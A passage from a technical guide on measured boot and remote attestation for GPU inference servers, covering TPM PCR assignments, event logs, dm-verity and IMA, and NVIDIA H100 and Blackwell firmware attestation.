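The profile forbids measuring clocks and serial numbers into the configuration registers, so that identical machines can share the same values. But PCRs 1 and 5 often differ across a fleet, because a network boot entry usually contains the network card's address and a partition table contains a random identifier for the disk. An operator comparing two identical GPU hosts should expect these differences and compare the individual log entries.

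A single change can also affect several entries. According to Dasharo's documentation, disabling a device can change a measured setting, remove the device's option ROM entry and alter the boot entries. Opening the setup menu adds an entry to PCR 4. On Dasharo firmware, the first boot after installation produces different measurements from the second because the firmware is still creating its Secure Boot variables. Sample values should therefore come from a later, uninterrupted boot.

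On GPU hosts, PCR 2 may not cover the firmware that runs on the GPU. The profile requires the hash of a card's UEFI driver, which the main CPU runs, but only recommends measuring the card's own firmware, using SPDM where the card supports it. The profile also warns that, even when the server measures this firmware, updating the card while the operating system is running leaves PCR 2 out of date until the next boot.

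### Reading a Dell server's log

NVIDIA's Infra Controller prepares physical servers for tenants. It starts each one from an inspection image called scout, which collects the PCR values and sends them to a central service. *Measured Boot Attestation*, part of the controller's documentation, summarises the event log of a Dell server. The firmware's part of the log reads as follows.

- PCR 0 has the root of trust's contents and version, several blocks of UEFI firmware, data from the ACPI tables (which describe the hardware to the operating system) and a separator. A new value should coincide with a firmware update. If there was no update, the operator has reason to take the host out of service. To find out whether the CPU or the firmware made the first measurement, the operator should look for an entry giving the starting locality.
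- PCR 1 has the DeployedMode and AuditMode variables, settings related to memory encryption, a table of devices, the boot order and boot entries such as Boot0001 and Boot0004. An unexpected boot entry would appear here. Under the profile, the two mode variables belong in PCR 1 only when deployed mode is on, and otherwise in PCR 7. This server was therefore probably in deployed mode, although the logged value would settle it.
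- PCR 2 has 29 driver measurements. Most entries identify the driver by its length, load address and device path, with no readable name. The operator should note which device path belongs to which card while the server is new. A thirtieth entry later on could then be traced to a slot.
- PCR 3 has only a separator, so no card driver recorded any configuration. If the separator is the usual four zero bytes, the SHA-256 value must be the `3d458cfe…` calculated above, whatever software the host runs.
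- PCR 4 has Dell's program `System_Services.efi`, entries for calling and returning from a boot program, and then `scout.efi`. The operator has to approve both programs. The profile warns verifiers against ignoring code from a boot attempt that seems to have failed, because malicious code that ran first could add entries that make it look as if it never ran.
- PCR 5 has a separator and the two entries for leaving boot services, so the handover to the operating system succeeded. There is no partition table, which fits a host that loaded its image over the network.
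- PCR 6 has only a separator. Dell recorded nothing of its own here.
- PCR 7 has the value `SecureBoot = 0x00`, the PK, KEK, db and dbx variables, and an entry for disabled DMA protection.

PCR 7 is the most important line. The server had a full set of Secure Boot variables, but SecureBoot was set to zero, so the firmware did not use them to check anything. No certificate approved `scout.efi`, so the firmware had none to record. The only evidence about that program is its hash in PCR 4 and the later entries for its contents in PCRs 8 to 11.

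The other entry concerns direct memory access (DMA), by which a device reads and writes main memory without going through the CPU. DMA protection limits which memory a device can reach during boot. Without it, a card running malicious firmware could overwrite a boot program after the UEFI firmware had hashed it, and the log would still show the approved hash. A GPU server has many devices that can use DMA, so leaving the protection off is a serious risk. Yao and Zimmer say that firmware should make this entry whenever the protection is off or weakened. The entry's absence is evidence that the protection was fully on only if the server's firmware follows that rule.

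A TPM could sign these values correctly, and they could also match earlier values. NVIDIA describes its system as "trust on first use", meaning that it assumes a server is in good condition at the start and uses its first measurements as the reference values. If those measurements had come from this Dell boot, later boots would pass with Secure Boot and DMA protection still off, so somebody has to read the log before approving the values.

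In its troubleshooting advice, NVIDIA shows a command that uses PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6 to approve every host automatically, and says to use it with caution. On this Dell server, PCRs 3, 5 and 6 would have had the same values with almost any image that booted over the network, and PCR 0 would have added information only about the firmware. Fixed reference values for those four registers would therefore not detect a replaced `scout.efi`.

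The log also omits much of the server's firmware. NVIDIA says measured boot is unsuitable for tracking firmware outside UEFI, and that its Infra Controller cannot use measured boot on DPUs because they have no TPM.

### Hash banks

A TPM can keep several complete sets of PCRs, called banks, each with its own hash function. A SHA-1 register holds 20 bytes, a SHA-256 register 32 and a SHA-384 register 48. The profile requires the firmware to extend every measurement into all active banks, so each log entry contains one hash per active bank.

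SHA-256 is the sensible default. With SHA-1, an attacker may be able to prepare two programs with the same hash, get the harmless one approved and boot the other. SHA-384 mainly matters to operators whose security rules require it. Intel's *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) event logs* (2024) points out that server makers differ in which banks they support. A log is usable only if its hash function matches an active bank.

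Firmware sometimes omits measurements from a bank. Dasharo combines two firmware projects, coreboot for the earliest stages and EDK II for UEFI. Before 2026, its coreboot stage could extend only one bank, while EDK II extended all the active ones. Where a hash was missing, the log contained a dummy value beginning `0100`. Newer versions can extend several banks, but they still omit SHA-384 by default.

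If the firmware leaves an active bank empty, its registers are still at zero when the operating system starts, so an intruder can extend the hashes from a clean boot into them and get the approved values. The operator should disable any bank it doesn't need and then print the rest with `tpm2_pcrread`. In a properly filled bank, none of PCRs 0 to 7 can be zero, because each has at least a separator. Checking for zeros would miss a half-filled bank like Dasharo's, so the operator should also look for dummy hashes in the log. If a server stores a hash of the log in the TPM, its maker might have to set up that storage again after the active banks change.

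### When the registers reset

PCRs 0 to 15 return to their starting values only when the whole host restarts and resets the TPM. A GPU server that has run for four months therefore has a four-month-old record of its firmware, even if the TPM signed that record a second ago. Linux's kexec feature can start a new kernel without restarting the firmware, so the old firmware entries stay in place and the host does not measure its firmware again.

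Any software can reset PCR 16, which is for debugging, and PCR 23, which is for applications, at any time. An intruder can therefore clear them and record false measurements, so a verifier should not use either as evidence of how a host booted.

PCRs 17 to 22 start with every bit set to one. They support a dynamic root of trust for measurement, in which the CPU begins a new chain of measurements after the firmware has finished. Intel provides this through Trusted Execution Technology, and AMD through an instruction called SKINIT. A loader places a small piece of launch code in memory and executes a special CPU instruction. The CPU then protects that code from interference by other cores and devices, resets the dynamic PCRs to zero and sends the code to the TPM for hashing. The TPM extends the result into PCR 17 before the CPU runs the code, which measures what follows.

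The reset uses locality 4, which is reserved for trusted hardware, so even an operating system started by a dynamic launch cannot reset PCR 17. If PCR 17 still has all its bits set, as on strongSwan's Ubuntu machine, no dynamic launch has taken place since the last restart.

A dynamic launch can shorten the list of code to approve for a GPU fleet. With a static root, the verifier has to consider the UEFI firmware and every option ROM, such as the 29 drivers on the Dell server. With a dynamic launch, it can leave out most of this code, which has finished running. It must still consider system management mode, firmware that stays in memory and can interrupt the operating system, unless the platform restricts what that code can reach. The firmware on the BMC and the GPUs also keeps running and needs separate checks.

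A dynamic launch takes more work to set up because the operator needs hardware that supports it and a suitable loader, such as the open-source tboot for Intel machines. The profile leaves the use of PCRs 17 to 22 to the server maker and the operating system, so there is no common table like the one for PCRs 0 to 7. For most operators it makes sense to get the static record right first, and to add a dynamic launch if frequent firmware changes make the expected values of PCRs 0 and 2 too difficult to maintain.

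## Carrying the record from the kernel to the application

The inference server, which loads a model and answers requests, is the program that matters most to a model owner. It starts several stages after the firmware hands over control. On Linux, GRUB, shim, the kernel and systemd (the software that starts and manages services on most distributions) each measure only some of these stages, using different PCRs and partly different logs.

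### Who writes to PCRs 8 to 15

The assignments below follow the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list that helps Linux projects avoid using the same register for different purposes. It describes common practice, and no software has to follow it.

| PCR | Extended by | Contents | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | GRUB | GRUB's commands and the kernel command line | Firmware event log |
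| 9 | GRUB and the kernel | Files that GRUB reads, initial RAM disk | Firmware event log |
| 10 | The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) | Individual files chosen by a policy | IMA log |
| 11 | systemd-stub, then systemd | Parts of a unified kernel image (UKI), then boot phases | Firmware event log, then systemd log |
| 12 | systemd-boot and systemd-stub | Command lines from outside the UKI, credentials, add-ons | Firmware event log |
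| 13 | systemd-stub | System extension images | Firmware event log |
| 14 | shim | Machine Owner Keys | Firmware event log |
| 15 | systemd | Disk key, machine ID, file system identifiers | systemd log |

GRUB records every command it executes, including those in its configuration files, so editing the boot menu can change PCR 8 even if the same kernel starts with the same options. In the Ubuntu log that strongSwan publishes, most of the 79 entries after GRUB starts are GRUB's own. According to GNU GRUB's manual, the bootloader measures nothing until its `tpm` module loads, so the module should be part of GRUB's core image. If the module never loads, PCR 8 stays at zero and is as open to false measurements as an empty hash bank. A verifier should therefore reject a GRUB host whose PCR 8 is zero.

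A UKI gives more predictable values. It begins with systemd-stub, a small program that the firmware or a bootloader starts. According to systemd's documentation, the stub processes the file's sections in a fixed order and extends PCR 11 twice for each, first with the section's name and then with its contents. The build server has all the sections, so it can calculate the resulting value before any host boots. The firmware also hashes the file and extends PCR 4 with that hash.

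After that, systemd adds a short string to PCR 11 at each milestone, such as `enter-initrd`, `leave-initrd` and `ready`. PCR 11 therefore has a different value in each phase, and the verifier has to check for the value that matches the phase in which it requests a quote. For a host that has finished booting, that is normally the value after `ready`.

A command line inside the UKI goes into PCR 11 with the other sections, while one supplied from outside goes into PCR 12. The difference is useful because a kernel option can turn off module signature checks or start a different first program. An operator who builds all options into the UKI can reject any host whose PCR 12 records an outside command line.

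PCR 15 identifies the machine and its disk. If the operator enables the disk measurement, systemd extends PCR 15 with a keyed hash derived from the disk's encryption key, name and identifier. Swapping in a disk with the same name and identifier but a different key changes the register's value, but someone who has the key can edit files on the original disk without changing it. Because systemd also measures the machine ID, which normally differs on every host, a fleet cannot share one reference value. By default, systemd makes these measurements only if the host booted through systemd-stub, so an ordinary GRUB host usually has nothing in PCR 15.

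One systemd service also writes to the firmware's registers. It extends the word `os-separator` into PCRs 0 to 7, 9 and 12 to 14 when programs outside the kernel first get access to the TPM. This separates the firmware's measurements from the operating system's, even if the firmware left out its own separator. A verifier that recalculates those PCRs from the firmware event log alone will find a mismatch even on a healthy host. PCR 3, for example, no longer ends at `3d458cfe…`.

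### Covering the root filesystem

The kernel and initial RAM disk are a few files, but the root filesystem contains tens of thousands. An operator can measure the root filesystem as a single read-only image or measure each file as the host uses it.

The single-image method normally uses dm-verity, a kernel feature that provides transparent, read-only integrity checking for block devices (Linux kernel documentation, *dm-verity*). The build server divides the image into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until one root hash remains. Whenever the kernel reads a data block, it checks the hashes on the path up to the root, and the read fails if any is wrong.

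With 32-byte hashes, one block holds 128 hashes. A 10 GiB image has 2,621,440 data blocks, so the levels of the tree need 20,480, 160, 2 and 1 blocks. The whole tree takes up about 81 MiB, or 0.8% of the image. The host checks only the blocks it reads, so it does not have to hash the whole image at startup.

The root hash must be in the record. An operator can put it on the command line inside the UKI. PCR 11 then covers the root hash, which in turn covers every block. If the root hash is in an unmeasured configuration file, an intruder can replace both the image and the hash.

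Red Hat's sealed images use a related method. The signed UKI contains a digest of the whole operating system image. The kernel checks each file against this digest when it is read, and returns an input/output error if the file has been modified. The seal does not cover the writable directories `/etc` and `/var`, so a service that takes its settings from `/etc` can still behave differently on two hosts with identical seals. The feature is a technology preview in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.2, and the documentation for the underlying tool, bootc's *composefs backend*, describes it as experimental and not yet suitable for production.

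IMA measures files individually. When a process runs a program, maps a library or opens a file that the policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds an entry to the IMA log and extends PCR 10. A measurement never blocks access, according to the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* page. A separate IMA function called appraisal can block it.

Most distributions include IMA, but unless the boot command line names a policy, its only rules are any built into the kernel. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, the operator has to load a policy file, as Red Hat's *Enabling remote attestation with IMA measurement* explains. The built-in `tcb` policy measures every program and library that runs, every file that root opens for reading, and kernel modules and firmware files. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* page gives a size of up to 300 bytes per log entry and a possible 5,000 entries at boot, growing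 to as many as 100,000. At 300 bytes per entry, the log would grow from about 1.5 MB to 30 MB. A verifier can record how far it has read and request only new entries.

The value of PCR 10 depends on the order in which programs start, which can vary between boots. Edgeless Systems' *Hardware attestation* describes Continuum 1.4, an AI inference system with a read-only, integrity-protected root filesystem. Customers can calculate its PCRs 4, 9 and 11 offline, but they cannot compare PCR 10 with a constant, so the verifier has to check the log entries against a policy.

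| | Read-only image with dm-verity | File measurements with IMA |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier compares | One PCR value that covers the root hash | Each log entry with a list of file hashes |
| Log entries | None beyond those for the UKI | Thousands |
| Stability | Same until the next image | PCR 10 can differ at every boot |
| Running cost | A check on blocks read from disk | A hash of the whole file at first use and after changes |
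| Updating | Build and sign an image, then restart | Add the new hashes, then install the package |
| What it misses | Files on writable disks | Files the policy skips, many scripts |

IMA usually adds little overhead while a system runs. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports no noticeable slowdown when researchers compiled the Linux kernel as root, with IMA measuring every program that ran and every file that root read. But a kernel build mostly opens small files, so the test is a poor guide to how long hashing a large model takes.

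Maintaining the file list is harder. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes experiments by Ruffin and colleagues with IMA and Keylime, an open-source verifier. Unexpected operating system updates made healthy hosts fail verification, and the researchers also found five ways for an attacker to avoid detection.

IMA's own rules leave some gaps in the log. The `tcb` policy skips tmpfs, the filesystem that keeps temporary files in memory, because nobody can approve their hashes in advance. An intruder can therefore copy a program to `/dev/shm`, which is normally a tmpfs, and run it without leaving an entry. By default, IMA also skips any hash that is already in the log. If an operator patches a vulnerable program and an intruder later restores the old version, no new entry appears until the host restarts. The kernel build option `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE`, described on the IMA documentation's *IMA Configuration*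 page, makes IMA log a file again when it changes back.

For a fleet of identical GPU hosts, the read-only image seems better. A custom IMA policy can then skip the sealed filesystem and measure programs that run from elsewhere, including tmpfs. A healthy host should produce few entries, and an unexpected one would be worth investigating.

### The path to a running inference server

The table compares an ordinary GRUB installation that has the `tpm` module loaded and Secure Boot enabled to a host that boots a UKI and a sealed image.

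| Step | Ordinary installation | UKI and sealed image |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | By default, PCR 9 | By default, PCRs 4 and 11 |
| Initial RAM disk | By default, PCR 9 | By default, PCRs 4 and 11 |
| Root filesystem as a whole | Not at all | By configuration, through the root hash |
| GPU driver module | Depends on how the kernel was built, PCR 10 | By configuration, if the driver is in the image |
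| Container image as a whole | Not at all | By configuration, if the sealed image fixes its digest |
| Server program | By configuration, PCR 10 | By configuration, in the sealed or container image |
| Model files | By configuration, PCR 10 | By configuration, with their own root hash or IMA |

**GPU driver.** A kernel built with `CONFIG_IMA_ARCH_POLICY` measures its modules whenever Secure Boot is on, even if the operator has loaded no IMA policy. IMA measures a module that the kernel reads from a file, but not one that a program passes to the kernel from memory. An intruder with root access can therefore load a module from memory to keep it out of the IMA log, although a kernel that enforces signatures will still refuse an unsigned module. The operator can check whether the GPU driver was measured by searching `/sys/kernel/security/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements` for its file name. IMA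 can also record a firmware file that the driver loads, but not what the GPU does with it.

A container runtime usually unpacks the image onto a writable disk and starts it without extending any PCR. IMA may record the programs inside the image, but its log will not identify the image they came from. The operator can fix this by putting the image's digest in the sealed filesystem and configuring the runtime to accept only that digest. A tag such as `latest` is not enough, because the owner of the image registry can point it at different software.

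Confidential Containers, which run inside confidential virtual machines, use a similar arrangement. As *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes, a policy lists the permitted image digests, and the CPU's signed report includes the policy's hash. A program inside the virtual machine checks the policy against that hash before starting any container.

systemd offers another way, which is to ship the inference server as a dm-verity image and start it with the `RootImage=` setting. Before activating the image, systemd records its root hash in an additional register, which systemd creates in the TPM and which behaves mostly like a PCR. Anyone with access to the TPM can delete and recreate such a register, so systemd records the register's identity in PCR 9 and permits the first write only from the initial RAM disk. An ordinary quote covers only PCRs, so the verifier has to request a signed value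 of this register separately.

**Server program.** IMA can measure a compiled server when it starts, but many inference servers are Python programs, and for these IMA's execution rule measures the Python interpreter. *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a proposal on Python's discussion forum, points out that these checks do not cover a script passed to the interpreter or the modules it imports. The `tcb` policy also measures what root reads, so it covers those files if the server runs as root, but running the server as root is bad practice. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes a way for an interpreter to have the kernel check a script before running it, which works only if the interpreter requests the check. A sealed image avoids the problem because it covers Python files too.

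Under the `tcb` policy, IMA hashes a model file only if root opens it, so it ignores the file when the server runs under another account. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. One processor core hashing 1 GB per second would need more than two minutes to hash it. Some operators may exempt files opened with direct I/O, a faster method of reading, in which case IMA does not measure them.

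The weights are usually better stored on a dm-verity volume or protected with fs-verity, which builds a hash tree for a single file. IMA can log the fs-verity digest without reading the whole file again. If the model owner sends encrypted weights after the host has passed its check, authenticated encryption can detect a changed file, so the boot record does not need to cover the weights.

### Testing the record with TPMSpy

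Lacko and Švenda tested whether Linux makes the measurements that its documentation lists. They ran Linux in a virtual machine with an emulated TPM and put their program, TPMSpy, on the connection between the two. TPMSpy copied every command sent to the TPM, and they compared this copy with the event log from inside the virtual machine. Software in the virtual machine could alter the event log but not the copy.

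The researchers booted each systemd version from 245 to 258 (released between 2020 and 2025) 1,000 times to find measurements whose order or value changed between boots. They used NixOS for these boots, a Linux distribution that makes old versions easy to reproduce, and also examined Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11. The event logs matched the captured commands, except for measurements that Linux writes to other logs.

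Version 245 of systemd extended PCR 8, although the documentation did not mention any use of the TPM until version 248. The researchers traced the measurement to code from February 2016 that made systemd-boot, systemd's own bootloader, record the kernel command line. Version 251 moved this measurement to PCR 12 to avoid a conflict with GRUB. An upgrade from version 250 could therefore change both registers even if the command line stayed the same.

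The entries for PCR 10, the later entries for PCR 11 and those for PCR 15 were missing from the main event log. IMA has its own log, partly because hundreds of entries might not fit in the memory that firmware reserves. Since version 255, systemd has written its entries to `/run/log/systemd/tpm2-measure.log`. Earlier versions wrote them only to the system journal. A host using all these features has to send the verifier three logs, or the verifier cannot explain the values of those PCRs. Keylime's *Attestation Security* lists the firmware and IMA logs as supported, but not systemd's. A Keylime operator therefore has to compare PCRs 11 and 15 with complete expected values.

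Some expected measurements were missing. On Fedora 43 with a UKI, the researchers found the machine ID in PCR 15 but not the file system identifiers they expected from the documentation. The disk key appeared only after they added a kernel option. The command line from outside the UKI was also missing from PCR 12, probably because the UKI contained its own, which belongs in PCR 11.

TPMSpy cannot detect a component that the system never measured, because no command for it reaches the TPM. The experiments used a virtual machine's firmware, so they give no evidence about the firmware of a physical GPU server. An operator can look for missing measurements by changing one component at a time on a spare host, from the initial RAM disk to a Python file in the inference server. If a change affects neither a PCR nor a log, the record does not cover that component.

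### What can happen after launch

Each measurement describes code at the moment the host loaded it. Suppose an attacker sends the inference server a request that exploits a memory error and takes control of the process. The attacker's code never exists as a file, so nothing measures it. The PCRs keep their values and the next quote passes. dm-verity does not help either, because it checks data as the kernel reads it from disk, not the copy already in memory.

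If the attacker then runs a program from a disk that IMA covers, IMA adds an entry to the log. But IMA is part of the kernel, and *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that many extensions of IMA still depend on a correct kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can stop IMA from measuring anything new, although the earlier entries remain in PCR 10.

systemd can also record the first login by each user since the last boot, in another of its additional registers. On an inference host that nobody should log in to, any entry is a reason to investigate. An attacker who enters through the inference server's own process does not log in and leaves no such entry.

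The boot phases in PCR 11 can protect some secrets from a later attack. The operator can configure the TPM to release a key only while PCR 11 has its value for the initial RAM disk phase. Once systemd records the next phase, the TPM will not release the key again until the host restarts. This protects a key that the host needs only during startup. But a disk encryption key stays in the kernel's memory while the disk is in use, so an attacker who controls the kernel can still read it.

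Restarting the host removes code that exists only in memory and makes the host measure everything again. Since GPU servers can run for months, the operator should set a maximum time between restarts, and restart sooner after a serious flaw in the kernel or the inference server becomes public.

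## Verifying the firmware of GPUs and other devices

The host's PCRs normally do not cover the firmware that runs inside its GPUs. They can cover the GPU's option ROM, because the main CPU runs that small driver during startup and the UEFI firmware measures it into PCR 2. To check the firmware running inside the GPU, a verifier needs a second signed report from the GPU itself. It also needs separate reports from the BMC, network cards and switches.

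### What the host can record about its devices

NVIDIA's H100 GPU gets its firmware from two places, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Flash memory on the board holds the video BIOS (VBIOS), and the GPU driver loads more firmware from files on the host. The driver starts after the UEFI firmware hands over control, so UEFI's boot measurements cannot include those files.

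If a device supports SPDM, the UEFI firmware can request the device's own measurements and add them to the event log. Version 1.06 of the Trusted Computing Group's firmware profile defines events for this, and a header file in FreeBSD lists two more for PCR 7.

| Event | What it records | PCR |
|---|---|---|
| `EV_EFI_SPDM_FIRMWARE_BLOB` | The device's firmware measurements | 0 for built-in devices, 2 for add-in devices |
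| `EV_EFI_SPDM_FIRMWARE_CONFIG` | The device's firmware configuration | 1 for built-in devices |
| `EV_EFI_SPDM_DEVICE_POLICY` | The rules for accepting devices' signatures | 7 |
| `EV_EFI_SPDM_DEVICE_AUTHORITY` | The authority that approved a device's signature | 7 |

Version 1.06 of the profile recommends the two firmware events but does not require them, so a server can comply without recording anything about its GPUs' internal firmware. The profile states that a later version may require both events.

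There is little evidence on whether shipping servers make these entries. TianoCore's *Checklist for Platform Developers* tells companies that build on the open-source EDK II firmware to measure SPDM devices into PCR 2. The copy of EDK II that QEMU distributes has code to describe PCI devices in such events, but its USB code is only a placeholder. A server maker still has to include and enable the code. NVIDIA's summary of the Dell log mentions no SPDM events, but it covers only one server, so operators would need to check their own model by searching its event log for "SPDM". Older tools may print only the event numbers, which are `0x800000E1` for firmware and `0x800000E2` for configuration.

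Even if a host records these events, the verifier gets only what the UEFI firmware collected at boot. On an H100, the driver loads firmware after that point, so the boot record doesn't cover it. It is better to get a fresh report from the GPU.

### SPDM and DICE

SPDM defines how one component, the requester, queries another, the responder. A typical exchange has three stages.

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and on the hash and signature algorithms.
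2. The requester asks for the device's certificate chain with `GET_CERTIFICATE` and checks that it leads to the manufacturer's root key.
3. The requester sends `GET_MEASUREMENTS` with a nonce. The device returns a numbered list of measurements and signs the exchange, including the nonce.

SPDM does not specify how a device gets its signing key. Many devices use a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which makes the key depend on the firmware. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret. At startup, read-only code hashes the first piece of replaceable firmware and combines the hash with that secret:

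`new secret = KDF(device secret, H(firmware))`

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way calculation that turns secrets into keys. The chip then hides the original secret until the next reset and derives an attestation key from the new secret. If one bit of the firmware changes, the attestation key changes, and the certificate for the old key no longer matches the new key.

A TPM's attestation key stays the same when the host's firmware changes, and only the PCR values differ. With DICE, however, altered firmware cannot sign with the approved firmware's key. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved firmware after it starts may be able to use that key, because the chip has already derived it from the correct firmware hash.

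### How an H100 starts

NVIDIA has published little about how its GPUs start. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the process on a server with eight H100s. They modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to record its messages to the GPU, intercepted calls to some of the closed software, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

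Three small processors inside the GPU are relevant to verifying its firmware. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises and manages the GPU. The third, SEC2, handles security tasks such as decrypting incoming data.

1. On boards that have one, an external root-of-trust chip checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own read-only code then checks it again.
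2. The host's driver takes two firmware images for the GSP from its installation package, a small first stage and a much larger main program, and puts them in ordinary host memory.
3. The driver sends the FSP the address of the first stage, together with its hash, public key and signature.
4. The FSP copies the first stage, checks NVIDIA's signature and allows it to run.
5. The first stage copies the main program into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it on the GSP.
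6. The GSP starts SEC2.

The descriptions of the first and last steps come from an NVIDIA engineer's answers in a developer forum thread about the GPU's roots of trust. The engineer considers the external chip the more fundamental root of trust because it starts first and controls the flash memory.

An intruder who controls the host can change the images in host memory, but the FSP should reject an altered first stage. Because the FSP copies the image before checking it, changing the original afterwards has no effect. As with bootloaders, an old release with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature, so the verifier needs the version numbers from the GPU's report.

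### The GPU's keys and its report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on each H100. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, much as in DICE. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report.

The complete chain has five certificates. Two come from the GPU, one for each key, and the driver supplies the other three, including NVIDIA's root certificate. An intruder who has altered the driver could supply a false root, so NVIDIA's verification software replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. The software then uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

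The report contains 64 measurement records. Each holds the measurement's type and size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or its configuration. The report also gives the VBIOS and driver versions, which the verifier uses to download a reference integrity manifest for each. These manifests are signed lists of the hashes that NVIDIA expects. The verifier checks their signatures and then compares the records with the lists.

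This comparison shows whether the firmware matches the version that the GPU reports, but not whether the operator wants that version. An old VBIOS with a valid manifest could pass, so the operator has to set its own minimum version.

"Driver version" is also misleading. In the forum thread on driver measurements, the original poster compiled and loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module, and the check still passed. The reply explains that the GPU's signed measurements cover the VBIOS, fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. The driver runs on the main CPU, so evidence about it has to come from the host, through IMA or a sealed image. Without that evidence, an intruder could run a malicious driver undetected alongside good GPU firmware.

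A repair can change a GPU's attestation report because the report covers fuses. An NVIDIA advisory describes a diagnostic procedure that programs fuses to permanently turn off faulty memory channels in Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the new measurements as legitimate, so the GPU fails attestation even though nobody has tampered with it. An operator who sees this failure should check the driver version and repair history before concluding that there has been an attack, but should still treat the GPU as untrusted until it passes attestation with a newer driver.

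Verification services turn the report into a shorter list of results. Intel (2026) gives an example for the B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU. It comes from Intel's attestation service, which passes GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking. These are the example's most useful entries for firmware.

| Entry | Value in the example | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|---|
| `secboot` | `true` | The GPU enforced signatures when it started |
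| `dbgstat` | `disabled` | Debugging access is off |
| `measres` | `success` | The measurements match the manifests |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | `true` | The firmware identity in the certificate matches the one in the report |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | `97.00.D9.00.35` | The VBIOS version to compare with the approved list |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | `590.48.01` | The driver version to compare with the approved list |

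The service should return eight sets of results for an eight-GPU server. It also gives one overall result, but that result covers only the GPUs whose evidence the service received. The operator should count the sets, because an intruder might leave out a GPU that would fail.

### What the researchers inferred, and what changed with Blackwell

Gu and colleagues could see messages going into and out of the GPU, but not what its closed firmware did with them. Their account of what the driver does during startup is therefore better supported than their account of what happens inside the chip.

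It is unclear which processor produces the report. NVIDIA's patents assign attestation to SEC2, while a 2023 company talk assigned it to the FSP. The researchers say that the evidence points to SEC2, and that only SEC2 can read the device identity key. However, the NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread on roots of trust says that an isolated part of the GSP's firmware signs the report. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 does not affect security, because the verifier has to trust both. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to check a signature. The choice of processor matters more after somebody finds a flaw in one processor's firmware, because the operator then has to know whether that processor could reach the keys.

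The researchers also could not observe how the GSP hands over to SEC2. They found driver code suggesting that on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, SEC2 can start the GSP in much the same way as the FSP does. They interpret this as NVIDIA moving early security work into SEC2, but driver code alone does not show whether SEC2 or the FSP starts the GSP on a particular Blackwell GPU.

A verifier does not have to handle this difference. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same software, steps and result format for a single Blackwell GPU as for a single Hopper GPU, although the reference values must match the Blackwell chip and its firmware.

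Support for using several GPUs together has also improved. On the researchers' server, only one H100 at a time could work in confidential-computing mode, which protects data on the GPU from the host's software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that, by June 2026, all eight B200s in a server were running in that mode. The paper measured speed and did not test security, so it shows that the configuration is usable but not whether its firmware checks are sound.

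The options for older GPUs are poor. A reply in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, describes SPDM on Ampere, the generation before Hopper, as more of a proof of concept. Operators therefore can't count on getting a signed firmware report from an Ampere GPU.

### Checks that work without confidential-computing mode

Many GPU servers run ordinary workloads without a confidential virtual machine, but their operators still want to know whether the GPU firmware is genuine. Earlier documentation for NVIDIA's attestation software, which reached version 1.0.0 in January 2026, listed a GPU connected to a confidential virtual machine as a requirement. The current documentation lists separate requirements for "general GPU attestation (non-CC)", where CC stands for confidential computing, and describes two ways to collect the evidence.

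NVIDIA has two libraries for attesting a GPU's firmware. Corelib talks to the firmware over SPDM and supports Blackwell GPUs on Linux. According to NVIDIA, it retrieves a report with firmware measurements, the certificate chain and the caller's nonce without needing confidential mode. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) works through the installed driver. An operator with Hopper GPUs should test NVML on one server with confidential mode off before building a policy on it.

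The startup signature checks probably work in both modes too, since an H100 needs the same processors and firmware to start in either. But like Secure Boot, these checks don't show a remote party which signed firmware version is running.

A report collected in ordinary mode also gives less assurance about the GPU's state after the check, because the host's administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through an address range on the PCIe bus, which connects the CPU and the GPU. Gu and colleagues tested how much confidential mode restricts this access by reading all 16 MB of the H100's main register range four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 1,042 reads, or about 0.02%, in confidential mode. Nearly all the other reads in confidential mode returned zero.

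Those 1,042 locations remain a small uncertainty, since NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do. The researchers only read them, so the test does not show whether an intruder could use them to change anything. The difference between the modes is still large. In ordinary mode, a genuine firmware report is good evidence that the VBIOS has not been replaced, but it does not stop a host administrator from later altering the model's weights in GPU memory.

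### AMD, other accelerators and Caliptra

The H100's design is a poor guide to accelerators from other makers, because SPDM standardises the messages and leaves the startup process to the manufacturer. A device can support SPDM and still be of little use to a verifier. An operator considering AMD's Instinct GPUs, or any other accelerator, should ask the maker for documents that answer these questions:

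- Does the device sign its measurements with a key that is unique to it, and does the signature include the verifier's nonce?
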